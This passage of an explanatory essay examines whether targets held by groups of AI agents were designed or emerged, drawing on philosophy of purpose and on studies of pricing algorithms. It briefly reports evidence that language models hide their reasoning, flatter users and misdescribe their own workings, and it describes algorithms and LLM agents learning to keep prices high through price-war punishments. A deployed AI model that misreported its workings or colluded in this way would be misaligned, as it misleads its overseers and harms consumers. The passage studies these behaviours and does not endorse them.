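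| Fifteen agents follow the instruction and five prefer 80% | 57.5% | 0.75 |
| Agents index files and delete stalled jobs without monitoring the load | 65% | 0 |

In the first group, the operator fully controls changes in the load but never asked for 65%. The extra five points came from whoever calibrated the tool. A sensitivity of one therefore shows that the value follows the instruction, but the investigator also has to check whether the two match.

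A sensitivity of zero is also ambiguous, because the test covers only the specifications that the investigator knows about and can change. The value may have emerged from the agents' habits, or it may come from a rule that the designer wrote and the operator has never seen. A single small change can also mislead, because some populations jump from one value to another instead of shifting gradually, as *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports. In those populations, a measured sensitivity holds only for changes of about the size the investigator tried.

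### Replacing or reweighting members

Pausing or replacing members shifts a virtual set point but not a target that all the members share. If five new agents that follow the instruction replace the five that prefer 80%, the load should fall to 60%. A gentler test is to make some agents react more strongly. If the load doesn't move, either those agents have the same set point as the group or they are not regulating the load.

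The most likely mistake is to replace agents with copies of the same model. The copies have the same unintended preference, so the load stays where it was, and the investigator wrongly concludes that somebody gave all the agents a common target. Replacements should come from a different model where possible. They should also start with empty memories and no access to shared notes, or they may learn the old value from the agents that stayed.

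Testing the members separately is unreliable because a group can develop preferences that its members don't show alone. Ashery and colleagues found models that had no significant preference among ten names on their first choice, but whose groups still favoured certain names. The preference appeared only after agents had interacted and built up different memories. Averaging the preferences of agents tested alone would have predicted that every name was equally likely.

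A designed load can also shift when the group's members change. The operator told fifteen agents to hold 53.3% because the other five preferred 80%, and this combination produced the 60% the operator wanted. If someone replaced those five with agents that preferred 60%, the load would drop to 55%. The test shows how the load depends on the group's membership, but the investigator needs other evidence to find out whether anyone chose the members to produce that load.

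### Rerunning from other random starts

If somebody specified a value, the group should reach it repeatedly, but if the value depended on early accidents, it should differ between runs. When Ashery and colleagues reran their naming game many times, different names won, which is good evidence that no one had specified the winner. Some names won much more often than others, so the outcome was not pure chance either.

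But getting the same result on every run is weak evidence of design. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that as groups of language-model agents grew, they became more likely to settle on one particular word of a pair. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. For one model and word pair, this happened with as few as two agents, while for another the outcome stayed uncertain up to about ten thousand. Nobody had specified which word to choose. The mixed pool would also return to 65% on every run, because the instructions and trained preferences would be the same each time.

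Variation between runs can be equally misleading. Suppose an operator starts fifty trial groups with the same vague instructions, they settle at different loads, and the operator deploys one because it settled at 60%. Reruns would scatter widely, just as if chance had produced the value, even though the operator selected for it. An investigator could detect the selection only by finding out about the other forty-nine groups.

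### Resetting the value

Rerunning a group cannot show whether it could hold a value that it never reaches by itself. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that in some large groups, the losing word would also be a stable convention, but no group starting from the usual conditions reaches it. An investigator can find such a value only by setting the group to that value and seeing whether it stays.

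In this test, the investigator would lower the pool's load to 50% and replace every record of the old load in the agents' memories and shared files, while leaving their instructions and training unchanged. An ordinary disturbance test changes only the load. If the group goes back to 65%, something that survived the reset is producing that value. If it stays at 50%, the old value depended on the group's history.

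Jørgensen and colleagues give an example of a group that would stay where it was reset. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive one point if they both choose 0, two points if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they stay at 0 although both would prefer to be at 1. If they were reset to 1, they would stay there. A single agent making both choices would have picked 1, so Jørgensen and colleagues do not count the pair as one agent when each just chooses its best response to the other.

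In an experiment close to this test, Ashery and colleagues started groups with every agent using the same name, then added a few agents that always used another. Groups could hold a name that rarely won by itself, but it took fewer of these committed agents to overturn it than to overturn a name that often won. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes two forces at work, a pull toward the majority and a bias toward one opinion. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, the pull tended to stay the same or grow slightly with group size, while the bias tended to shrink. This suggests that a large group is more likely than a small one to stay where a reset puts it, so a trial with twenty agents may not predict what two hundred will do.

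The load would return to 65% whether the agents were following an instruction or an unintended preference, so the return does not show who chose that value. The operator may also be keeping the load there, for example with a script that restarts the agents whenever the load moves away from 65%. Switching the script off tests this directly. If the load then drifts away, the script was holding it there, and if it stays, the agents can hold it without the script.

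### Asking the agents

These tests would be unnecessary if the agents could report where their target came from. In 1969 Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician, distinguished between taciturn systems, whose goals an observer must infer or assert, and language-oriented systems, which can state their goals and which people can ask or instruct to adopt new ones. The homeostat is taciturn, since Ashby could learn what it was doing only by pushing its magnets. Agents built on language models are language-oriented, so an operator can ask them what load they are trying to maintain.

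In the mixed pool, fifteen agents would probably answer 60%. The other five might answer 80%, or they might describe only their own work, because an agent can't necessarily report a trained preference. None would have reason to give 65% as a target, although some might have noticed that the load is usually about that. The group may therefore be taciturn even if each member is language-oriented. In the naming game, an agent could have reported its own choice but not the convention of its group of 24, because its instructions never mentioned a group.

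Questions about what agents believe can distinguish groups that behave alike. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) defines a norm as a shared way of acting, combined with beliefs about what others typically do and about what one ought to do. Agents may keep the pool's load at 65% because they expect the others to or because they believe they all should, and their behaviour may be the same either way. In the second case, they represent 65% as a target, so it is no longer a virtual set point. The investigator would still have to ask where they got the belief to tell whether the target was designed.

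The answers may also be wrong. Najarro and colleagues cite evidence that language models sometimes hide their reasoning, tell people what they want to hear, or give unreliable accounts of their own workings. They also cite evidence that models have a limited ability to introspect. They recommend checking agents' reports against other evidence, such as their tool use and shared files. In the pool, if an agent reports that it postpones work whenever the load passes 60%, the operator can show it a false reading of 70% and see whether it postpones work.

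Asking an agent what its target is may also give it one. An agent that can take instructions in ordinary language may treat the question as a hint and settle on a target load it did not have before. If it then writes its answer into a memory file, later investigators will find a target that the first interview created. It is safer to interview copies of the agents, or to leave the interviews until after the other tests.

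## Whether a target that emerged belongs to the group itself

Suppose an investigator runs all of these tests on the computer pool and finds that no designer or operator chose its load of 65%. This would not show that the target belongs to the group, even if it belongs to nobody else, because a value that nobody chose can still make no difference to the group that defends it.

A derived purpose comes only from whoever made or uses a thing, as a coffee machine is for making coffee. An intrinsic purpose comes from a system's own organisation, regardless of what anyone else wants from it. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, point out that the same machine can be broken for one user and working properly for another, because the standard comes from the user. A bacterium that swims away from food seems to be doing badly by its own standard,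 whereas it makes little sense to say that a planet fails to follow its orbit. If the pool's load rose to 80%, the operator might count that as a failure, but it is less clear whether anything would have gone wrong for the group.

### The argument from organisms to machines

The argument that machines have only derived purposes goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790). In a watch, one wheel moves another, but no wheel produces another, and the watch cannot replace a missing part. A tree grows its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. Kant concluded that a watch is caused by a watchmaker outside it, while the parts of an organism are causes and effects of one another. He doubted that science could explain this mutual causation. According to *On the naturalisation of teleology* (García-Valdecasas, 2021), Kant held that we have to treat organisms as if they had purposes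 without being able to say exactly why.

In the early 1950s the philosopher Hans Jonas used a similar contrast to attack cybernetics, which had defined purpose as behaviour guided by error. Imagine a torpedo with a human pilot. The purpose of the trip is the pilot's, and the torpedo is an instrument. Now replace the pilot with a device that reads the sensors and moves the rudder. Jonas saw no reason to think that the device had acquired the pilot's purpose, or that the torpedo as a whole had. Neither of them needs anything, and neither can stop itself from wearing out. The argument runs roughly as follows:

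1. A system has a purpose of its own only if it needs something, so that events can go well or badly for it.
2. An organism has needs because its parts constantly break down, and it exists only as long as it keeps rebuilding them.
3. A machine does not have to do anything to go on existing. Other people made its parts, and the parts remain whether or not it reaches its target.
4. Feedback reduces the difference between a state and a target, but it does not make the machine's existence depend on the target.
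5. A feedback machine therefore serves a purpose without having one, and the purpose it serves is that of whoever made or uses it.

A thermostat can lie in a drawer for a year and still be a thermostat, but an animal cannot stop all its processes and restart them later. The torpedo is an extreme case because it destroys itself when it reaches its target.

The claim about machines is the easiest to doubt, because it describes the machines people have built so far, and someone might build one that has to work to stay in existence. The claim that purposes require needs is harder to assess. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, yet the sting seems as purposeful as anything a bee does. If purposes depend on self-maintenance, the sting must help maintain something, and the obvious answer is the colony. If that is right, a group can have needs that differ from those of its members.

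### Di Paolo's robot

Ezequiel Di Paolo accepts most of Jonas's argument and applies it to robots. He thinks an animal generates its own purposes, but a robot has a purpose only because someone else imposed a link between what it does and what happens inside it. Di Paolo (2010) develops this position in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, partly by returning to his earlier simulations, based on Ashby's homeostat, of robots with distorted vision.

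The simulated robot had two wheels, a light sensor on each side and a small artificial neural network connecting the sensors to the wheels. Whenever a neuron's activity went outside certain limits, its connections changed until the activity came back within them. Di Paolo produced the networks by artificial evolution, repeatedly copying the most successful ones with small random changes. Robots scored higher for approaching lights and for keeping their neurons' activity within the limits.

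Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, which had never happened during the robots' evolution. A light on the left now registered on the right, so the robots steered away from it. The swap also drove neurons outside their limits, which set off changes in the connections. In about half of the runs that had produced robots with stable long-term behaviour, the robots eventually began to approach lights again.

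A robot that recovers its old behaviour after such a disruption seems to have a goal of reaching the light. Di Paolo concluded that this goal was only apparently internal. The robot's mechanism restored the activity of its neurons, and this restored light-seeking only because evolution had linked the two under a scoring rule he had written. If he had rewarded robots for avoiding light, the same mechanism could have restored avoidance. Some runs failed to adapt, as one would expect if the link was loose, since a robot's neurons can settle within their limits while the robot faces away from the light. An animal's neurons can't stay within their limits indefinitely after it stops finding food, because they die when the animal starves.

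The mixed pool, in which fifteen agents follow an instruction to hold 60% and five prefer 80%, is further from having a purpose than the robot is. A disturbance test would show that the group defends 65%, but the group doesn't need that value, since the agents would go on existing at 50% or at 80%. Nobody made the group or uses it to hold 65% either, so the value serves no purpose, not even a derived one.

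### Systems that maintain themselves

Jonas thought that people recognise purposes in other living things because they are alive themselves, and that physics could never reveal those purposes. Several biologists and philosophers have since tried to describe the relevant difference in ordinary causal terms. Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich gave one of the main accounts in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?* (2017). *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich 2024) explains that account and Bich's revision of it.

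The account starts from constraints, which are structures that channel a process without being used up by it. A pipe constrains the flow of water, and an enzyme constrains a chemical reaction. Someone has to make and repair the pipe, but a cell makes its own enzymes, using processes that other enzymes constrain. If constraint A helps produce B, B helps produce C, and C helps produce A, the three keep one another in existence. Mossio and Bich call this closure of constraints. The system exists because of what it does, and they say its goal is to maintain the conditions for its own existence.

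This gives a reason to deny that the mixed pool has a goal, even though its load returns to 65% after every disturbance. Bich distinguishes having a goal from converging on a final state. Such a final state is an effect of the processes that lead to it and plays no part in causing them. The 65% load is an effect of twenty agents' set points, and it does nothing to maintain those agents or their set points.

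### How a system could establish its own norms

A norm in this literature is a standard by which something can go well or badly for a system. Barandiaran and Egbert distinguish the processes that establish a norm from the behaviour that follows it, and criticise most models for including only one. Either the modeller sets the limits and studies how a system stays inside them, as Ashby did with his magnets, or the limits come from the system's chemistry and the model includes no behaviour. They built a model that includes both the processes that establish a norm and the behaviour that follows it.

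Their simplified cell contains a substance that makes more of itself from food and also decays. If A is the concentration of the substance and F that of the food, then with their figures

dA/dt = −0.075A³ + 0.5F·A² − A.

The second term is the production of A from food, and the first is the reverse reaction, which matters mainly when A is abundant. The last term is the decay of A. If F stays at 1.4, A stops changing at three values: 0, about 1.76 and about 7.57. In a cell that starts above 1.76, A moves to 7.57 and stays there, while in one that starts below 1.76, it falls to 0. When F is below about 1.1, A falls to 0 in every cell, however much the cell starts with.

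Barandiaran and Egbert chose the reaction rates, much as Watson and Lovelock chose the temperature at which their daisies grow best, but they did not set the limit of 1.76, which follows from those rates. They call a cell viable if it will survive with the food it now has, and precarious if it will die unless the food increases in time. For each precarious state they work out the smallest steady increase in food that would save the cell, and they call the set of these values the normative field. A cell with plenty of A needs a small increase, and a cell with little A and little food needs a large one. The standard is therefore a matter of degree, unlike a boundary that only separates living cells from dead ones.

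They then let the cell swim. It moves straight while food seems to be increasing and turns at random when it seems to be decreasing. Behaviour follows the norm if it changes the food supply in the direction the normative field requires. Of the three typical cells they show, two reached the viable region, one after some wrong turns. The third died, although it was moving in the right direction for part of the time.

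Nothing inside the cell represents the norm. Barandiaran and Egbert call norms virtual because they concern what would happen to the system under various conditions. A norm is like a virtual set point in that respect, but a virtual set point is the value at which a group actually holds something, while a norm is the value at which the group would have to hold it to continue. If the two differ, the group steadily maintains a value that will destroy it.

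The swimming cell also follows its norm blindly, because it responds to the food outside and would swim the same way whether its own store of A was high or almost gone. Barandiaran and Egbert suggest that agency in the full sense may require the processes that establish the norm to affect the behaviour that follows it. A cell could meet this requirement by responding to A, and they cite evidence that many species of bacteria adjust their movements to their own metabolism.

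### A pool that pays for its own machines

A group of AI agents could be constructed with a similar norm. Suppose the operator leaves and the twenty agents have to rent the pool. If they run out of money, the owner of the machines deletes the agents and their files. Customers pay two credits a day for each percentage point of load whose jobs finish on time. All jobs finish on time at loads up to 65%, but half are late at 90%. The table gives the group's daily income and what remains after a rent of 110 or 130 credits.

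| Load | Income | Left after rent of 110 | Left after rent of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | −10 | −30 |
| 60% | 120 | 10 | −10 |
| 65% | 130 | 20 | 0 |
| 90% | 90 | −20 | −40 |

With a rent of 110, the group breaks even at a load of 55% and loses money below that. If the load has fallen to 50% and the group has 200 credits saved, it can survive by raising the load an eighth of a point a day, since it will lose an average of five credits a day over the forty days it takes to reach 55%. If it has only 10 credits, it has to raise the load by 2.5 points a day. These rates are the pool's equivalent of the normative field.

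Now suppose the agents hold the load at 60% because they are still following the departed operator's instruction, so the target was designed. But a load of 60% now pays for the machines on which the agents run, so holding it there helps to preserve them. On the organisational account, the target has begun to serve a purpose of the group's own, although its origin has not changed. In the mixed pool, where an operator pays the bills, the load of 65% emerged from the agents' interaction but does nothing for the group. Whether a target emerged and whether it belongs to the group are therefore separate questions.

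The self-funding pool doesn't strictly need a load of 60%, since it would also survive at 65%. Its situation establishes a range, as Ashby's limits did, and the position within that range still comes from the old instruction. An investigator could truthfully report that the group needs to stay above 55%, but that wouldn't be grounds for calling 60% the group's own target.

Raising the rent to 130 would show whether the group's needs have any influence on the load. At 60% load, the group would then lose ten credits a day. Agents that only follow the instruction will hold the load there until the money runs out, cancelling disturbances as efficiently as before. They follow the norm blindly, and only while the instruction happens to agree with it. Agents that watch their savings and can depart from the instruction will move to 65%. The investigator changes only what the group must do to continue,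 and leaves the instructions and the load as they were.

Existing groups of agents have parts of this arrangement. The six agents in Najarro and colleagues' experiment could edit the files that shaped their own behaviour, which is a small loop of the kind Mossio and Bich describe. The model, the machines and the electricity came from outside. That alone does not disqualify the group, since organisms depend on sunlight and food that they do not make, and the organisational account requires a system to produce only some of its own constraints. It is unclear how many it has to produce, and this matters a great deal for software because agents can rewrite their own instructions long before they can make a processor.

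### Ecosystems and whirlpools

The self-funding pool is a system above the level of its members, and the 2017 account does not clearly settle whether such systems have goals. Bich considers ecosystems. If some of them achieve closure of constraints, the account implies that they have goals, yet people hesitate to say that a forest pursues a goal, though they readily say it of an organism. Bich takes this hesitation as a sign that something is missing from the account. The hesitation is weaker evidence in the case of groups of AI agents, because they can take in information, issue instructions and divide up work in ways that a forest cannot.

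A similar doubt arises at the other end of the scale. A thin layer of water heated from below can form a regular pattern of circulating cells. On some interpretations, the pattern guides the water's movement, which in turn maintains the pattern. Whirlpools are another example. Mossio and Bich left it partly open whether such things determine themselves, and hence whether they have goals. Bich now thinks there is good reason to say they do not, since they depend entirely on outside conditions, but he concedes that closure alone does not draw a principled line.

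Bich's remedy is to add regulation, in the strict sense that Leite and colleagues describe. A living cell makes a protein when it needs it, and produces more of the energy-carrying molecule ATP when the supply is low. Specialised parts of the cell respond to conditions inside or outside it by switching other parts on or off. Certain kinase enzymes, for example, activate or inhibit metabolic enzymes when a signal is present. Bich concludes that a feedback loop alone serves a purpose, while a self-producing system has a purpose of its own and actively pursues it if the system also regulates itself.

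In the rented pool, an agent that read the group's savings and told the others which jobs to accept would be a regulator in this sense. If all twenty agents instead worked faster when their own pay fell, the load might recover just as well, but the group would have no specialised part that regulated the rest. On Bich's revised account, whether the group pursues a goal depends partly on how it is organised, and its performance in a disturbance test cannot show how it is organised.

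García-Valdecasas doubts that any amount of closure is enough for a purpose, because a purpose has to be for the good of someone or something. His example is three kinds of molecule, each of which speeds up the production of the next in a circle. The set maintains itself in a way, but the new molecules are not the old ones, and "the set" is only a name for them all, so no individual is better off. He also argues that a part's making some effect possible does not show that the part is there for that effect, since a heart is necessary for heart attacks as well as for circulating blood. To know which effects are purposes, we already have to know what is good for the organism.

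This objection has some force against the rented pool. Suppose the agents replace one another until none of the original twenty is left, change all their files and move to new machines. If the load is still above 55%, it isn't obvious who has benefited. The group might be only a name for whichever agents are paying the rent that month. A defender of the organisational account can answer that organisms also replace their material, and that the beneficiary is the organisation that persists. García-Valdecasas replies that the account assumes this individual without arguing for it. He proposes that a higher-order constraint has to hold the other constraints together and keep the whole from dissolving.

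The alternative he favours is teleodynamics, a theory of the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Processes such as whirlpools tend to use up the energy differences that drive them, so left alone they end themselves. Deacon's hypothetical example of a system that avoids this is the autogen, in which two processes support and restrain each other. One is a circle of self-producing molecules, and the other is the self-assembly of a shell from one of their by-products. The circle supplies material for the shell, and the shell closes around the molecules and stops them from using up their supplies. If the shell breaks where there is fresh material, the reactions start again and can rebuild it or produce several copies.

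One could build something similar from agents, with some bringing in paid work and others refusing jobs before the machines became too busy to finish on time. The second group would keep the first from ruining the business, and the first would earn the money both groups need. This probably would not satisfy someone who had rejected closure because it lacks a beneficiary, since mutual restraint explains why a system lasts but not why lasting should be good for it. García-Valdecasas himself raises the concern that teleodynamics might assume the benefit it is supposed to explain.

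### Habits that keep themselves going

If an intrinsic purpose requires metabolism or something equivalent, most groups of AI agents are a long way from having one. Di Paolo raises a less demanding possibility, that a habit could be an autonomous identity over and above the organism that has it. The idea is that a habit sustains itself through use. Each time a person acts on it, they become more likely to do so again, and if they stop for long enough, it disappears. A habit can therefore persist or perish, as an organism can, without being alive. It also need not be good for the organism, as with smoking.

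For robotics, this would mean equipping a robot to form habits instead of rewarding it for a task. If approaching lights were a habit of this kind, swapping the sensors would threaten the habit directly. The robot could then recover because the habit sustained itself, without relying on a designer's link between lights and stable neurons.

Among the groups considered so far, those in Ashery and colleagues' naming game come closest to this. Each use of a name gave the next partner a reason to use it too, so the convention existed only because agents kept using it. The mixed pool's load of 65% is different, because the set points behind it are in instructions and trained preferences that persist even when no agent acts on them. If an investigator reset both groups, the pool would go back to 65%, but the old convention might not return. Switching the agents off for a few weeks would not show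 this difference, because their stored files would stay the same.

The habit proposal has its own version of the whirlpool problem. A river cuts a channel, and the channel directs the water so that it keeps cutting. The channel persists through use and silts up without it, but few people would say it has a purpose. Di Paolo's wider theory suggests a way to exclude the channel, because he treats agency as a system's regulation of its dealings with its surroundings according to what it needs to continue. A river changes nothing to protect its channel. The naming groups do resist a few agents that insist on another name, but this resistance comes from the same imitation that produced the convention, and no agent acts to protect the convention. The groups would qualify more clearly if agents began to correct newcomers or avoid partners who used the wrong name.

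### Purposes from a history of selection

All these accounts are based on how a system works now, whereas the philosopher Ruth Millikan's is based on its history. She holds that a heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped bring later hearts into existence. A deformed heart that has never pumped anything still has that purpose, which is why we can call it defective. Barandiaran and Egbert describe this approach as the mainstream way of explaining norms scientifically.

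On Millikan's account, whether a group of agents has a purpose depends on its history. Suppose a company runs many pools of agents, repeatedly copies the ones that keep the most customers and closes the rest. Pools that hold their load near 65% keep the most customers, though nobody at the company has noticed this. After many rounds, the surviving pools hold 65% because earlier pools that did so were copied. On this account, holding 65% is now the purpose of their arrangement, even though nobody intended it. The pools need not maintain themselves, since the company pays for everything. A newly assembled pool that reached the same arrangement by chance would have no such purpose, even if every file in it were identical.

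Millikan accepts the corresponding result for living things. If a freak accident produced an exact double of a person, the organ in its chest would beat like a heart but would not have a heart's function. Someone who thinks that purposes depend on present organisation would see this as a reason to reject the theory. Supporters of this organisational approach also argue that Millikan has the order backwards. According to Barandiaran and Egbert, they hold that selection favours a trait because it already does something for the organism. Bich reports a similar criticism, that natural selection presupposes individuals that keep themselves alive and reproduce. This argument is persuasive for organisms but less so for AI agents, because a company can select among groups that do nothing to keep themselves going.

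On Millikan's theory, something new can also have a purpose. A chameleon's colouring mechanism evolved to match whatever the animal is sitting on. If a chameleon sits on a patterned cloth no chameleon has encountered, its new colours still have the purpose of matching that cloth. Agents whose training rewarded them for keeping shared machines responsive might likewise settle at 65% in a pool their designer never imagined. If they hold that load because it keeps the machines responsive, the value has a purpose that comes from their training, though nobody specified the number. The accidental average in the mixed pool has no such origin. Training shaped the five agents' preference and people wrote the others' instruction, but nothing selected the result of combining them.

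Daniel Dennett denied that any purpose is intrinsic. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he imagined someone who wants to be alive in the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect their frozen body until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and bargain with other robots, so its builder gives it the ability to form plans and revise its goals. It may end up pursuing things the builder never thought of. Dennett argued that human beings are in the same position with respect to their genes, because natural selection built them as machines for preserving genes. If the robot's purposes all derive from its builder's, then human purposes are also derived, and no one has original ones.

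The argument challenges Jonas's view that the pilot had a purpose but the device that replaced the pilot did not. A defender of the organisational account can accept that natural selection produced people and still distinguish them from the torpedo. A person who stops eating will die, whatever their genes were selected for, while the torpedo has nothing comparable to lose. Dennett's robot is harder for this reply to handle because it has to find energy and protect itself. By the organisational standard, it may have acquired purposes of its own, even though its builder designed it for somebody else's survival.

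Dennett instead asks whether we can reliably predict a system by treating it as if it had goals. This might work for the rented pool, since anyone who assumes that the group is trying to stay solvent can predict that it will raise its load when the rent goes up, without knowing how its agents work. Someone who assumes that the mixed pool wants 65% will correctly predict that it returns there after an extra batch of jobs, but will be wrong once the operator removes the five agents that prefer 80%, because the load then falls to 60%. Jørgensen and colleagues' test for collective agency also requires predictions to hold up after interventions on the members.

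## Pricing algorithms and prices that nobody set

Economists have disturbed pairs of pricing algorithms and recorded how the prices changed, which nobody can do with the invented computer pool. They were concerned about competition law. Many sellers let software choose their prices, and if the software learns by itself to keep prices high, a court may find no agreement between people to prosecute. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment that much of the later work builds on or disputes.

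### A market with two sellers

Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every period they choose their prices at the same moment. If pᵢ is seller i's price, its sales are

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1),

and its profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying neither product. A seller that lowers its price therefore gains some customers from its rival and some who would have bought nothing.

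Economists compare the outcome with two benchmark prices, neither of which is a target in the sellers' software. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither seller could earn more in a given period by changing only its own price. At the monopoly price, about 1.92, the sellers' combined profit is highest. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) puts each seller's profit per period at 0.223 at the competitive price and 0.338 at the monopoly price.

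Each seller uses Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error. It can charge any of 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, and it remembers what both sellers charged in the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For each one, the algorithm estimates how much it will earn from then on if it charges each of the 15 prices, so its table has 3,375 entries. After charging price a in situation s, it updates one of them:

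new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[π + δ·max Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the profit the algorithm has just earned, and the last term is the highest estimate in the new situation s′. The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, determines how far the entry moves. The discount factor δ, 0.95, is the weight given to later profit. If the profit is 0.34 and the highest estimate in the new situation is 6, an entry of 5 becomes 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.16.

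The algorithm normally charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes explores by choosing a price at random. The chance of exploring starts at 100%, falls to 67% after 100,000 periods, and is below 2% after a million. Calvano and colleagues ended each run once neither seller's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods.

Across 1,000 runs, the sellers' profits averaged 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Each seller earned about 0.32 per period, 44% more than at the competitive price. The 85% figure fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

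### Forcing one seller to undercut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues took control of one seller after it had finished learning. They made it cut its price for one period, then let it return to its learned strategy. The table gives the average prices in the period after the cut, for cases where both sellers had been charging 1.78 before it.

| Price forced on one seller | That seller's next price | The other seller's next price |
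|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

Both prices then rose again, in most cases within five to seven periods. The seller forced to undercut lost 3–4% of its discounted profits because of the price war, and undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

The return alone would be weak evidence that the sellers were defending a price. A seller that charged 1.78 whatever happened would also go back to 1.78 as soon as the researchers stopped setting its price. The other seller's reaction is more informative, because that seller cut its price even though the researchers were not controlling it.

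Unlike a thermostat, the sellers at first made the disturbance bigger. When the researchers lowered one price by 0.04, both sellers went on to charge about 0.23 less than before. An investigator who looked only at the next period would conclude that nothing was regulating the price. But the price war protects the high price by making it unprofitable to undercut. Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that depend on rewards and punishments of this kind.

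The mechanism is easier to follow in den Boer and colleagues' version, where sellers can charge only the competitive or the monopoly price. One strategy the algorithms learn is win-stay lose-shift, in which a seller charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last period, and the low price if they didn't. Suppose both are charging the high price and someone forces one of them to undercut. That seller earns 0.368 that period, a gain of 0.030. Because the prices now differ, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and earn 0.223 each, which is 0.115 less than when both charge the high price. The prices then match again, so both return to the high price. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful algorithms in its simplified market also learned this strategy.

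Calvano and colleagues argued that a system merely coming to rest would not respond to a small price cut with a larger one. Den Boer and colleagues reply that strategies with no scheme of reward and punishment can produce the same pattern. The return is also less surprising than it looks, because once learning has stopped, each pair of prices always leads to the same next pair, and with only 225 pairs the sellers must eventually settle or cycle. They need not end up in the same place from every starting pair, but in 92% of runs they did reach the same long-run prices.

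Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises set off price wars, as price cuts do. Some of their algorithms even settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalised departures from them. A cartel would have little reason to punish a price rise, since a seller normally benefits when its rival charges more, but a pair of algorithms defending a particular price would react to changes in either direction. The finding therefore casts more doubt on calling this behaviour "collusion" than on the claim that the algorithms defend a price.

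### High prices from incomplete learning

Prices can also stay high because the sellers never discover that undercutting would be profitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call this spurious collusion. They studied a market where two sellers offered identical products that cost 1 to make and sold for up to 2. The sellers had no memory, so neither could react to what the other had charged. When the sellers explored prices at random, the price almost always fell to about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

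The price stayed much higher when the sellers explored using a different method, one that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had used in earlier experiments. Under this method, every estimate in the table starts out too high. Any price a seller tries earns less than estimated, so the seller lowers that estimate and tries another price. This continues until the estimates match what the seller is earning, which can happen before the seller has learned what undercutting is worth.

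The forced price cut showed which sellers were defending their high price. Sellers that had explored at random, could remember the last prices and gave weight to future profit responded with a price war. Sellers that had started with high estimates did not respond this way if they had no memory or gave almost all weight to current profit.

Researchers still dispute how much of the 2020 result comes from incomplete learning. When den Boer and colleagues ran their two-price version 1,000 times, 41% of the runs ended with both sellers using win-stay lose-shift. About 53% ended with strategies that were not best responses to each other, though prices were sometimes still high. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) also presents evidence that high profits can come from too little exploration. But in the 2020 experiment, profits were generally highest when the algorithms explored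 extensively. In about half of the runs at the main settings, each seller was responding to the other as well as it could, and on average the sellers were giving up only 0.2% of their profits. Incomplete learning is therefore unlikely to explain most of the high prices in that experiment, though it clearly explains some in others.

Critics also point out that prices become competitive if the algorithm calculates what every other price would have earned after each period. The 2023 paper replies that such an algorithm needs information about the market, and that Asker and colleagues had built into theirs the assumption that rivals would behave competitively.

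*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025; revised November 2026) proves that sellers can settle on a high price by chance. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and the sellers all charge the same high price in the first few periods. The estimate for that price grows while the others stay at zero, so the sellers become more likely to choose it again. If they keep choosing it until exploration ends, they will charge it from then on without having tried to undercut each other. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so the early random choices determine the outcome, much as the homeostat stops at the first switch positions that work. The proof shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. If two sellers each choose at random among 15 prices, the chance that both start with a particular price is 1 in 225.

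A price like this might not recover after one seller was forced to undercut the others if the sellers were still learning, because that seller could learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues' test doesn't cover this possibility, since its sellers followed strategies they had already learned.

Prices can also end up high without threats or too little exploration. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that estimate demand with a faulty model and then charge the price that looks best. For example, a seller that leaves its rivals out of the model may underestimate how many customers it would lose by raising its price. The paper also reports a 2025 result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues. Prices rise above the competitive level if one seller uses any algorithm that does about as well in the long run as the best fixed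 price, and the other seller optimises against that algorithm.

### Language models as sellers

At a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to finish learning. Even if each period lasted a few minutes, this would take years. Language models can start setting prices without this training.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the same market for 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and two files of plans and insights it had written for itself. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Their instructions made maximising the user's long-run profit the top priority and didn't mention cooperating with the competitor.

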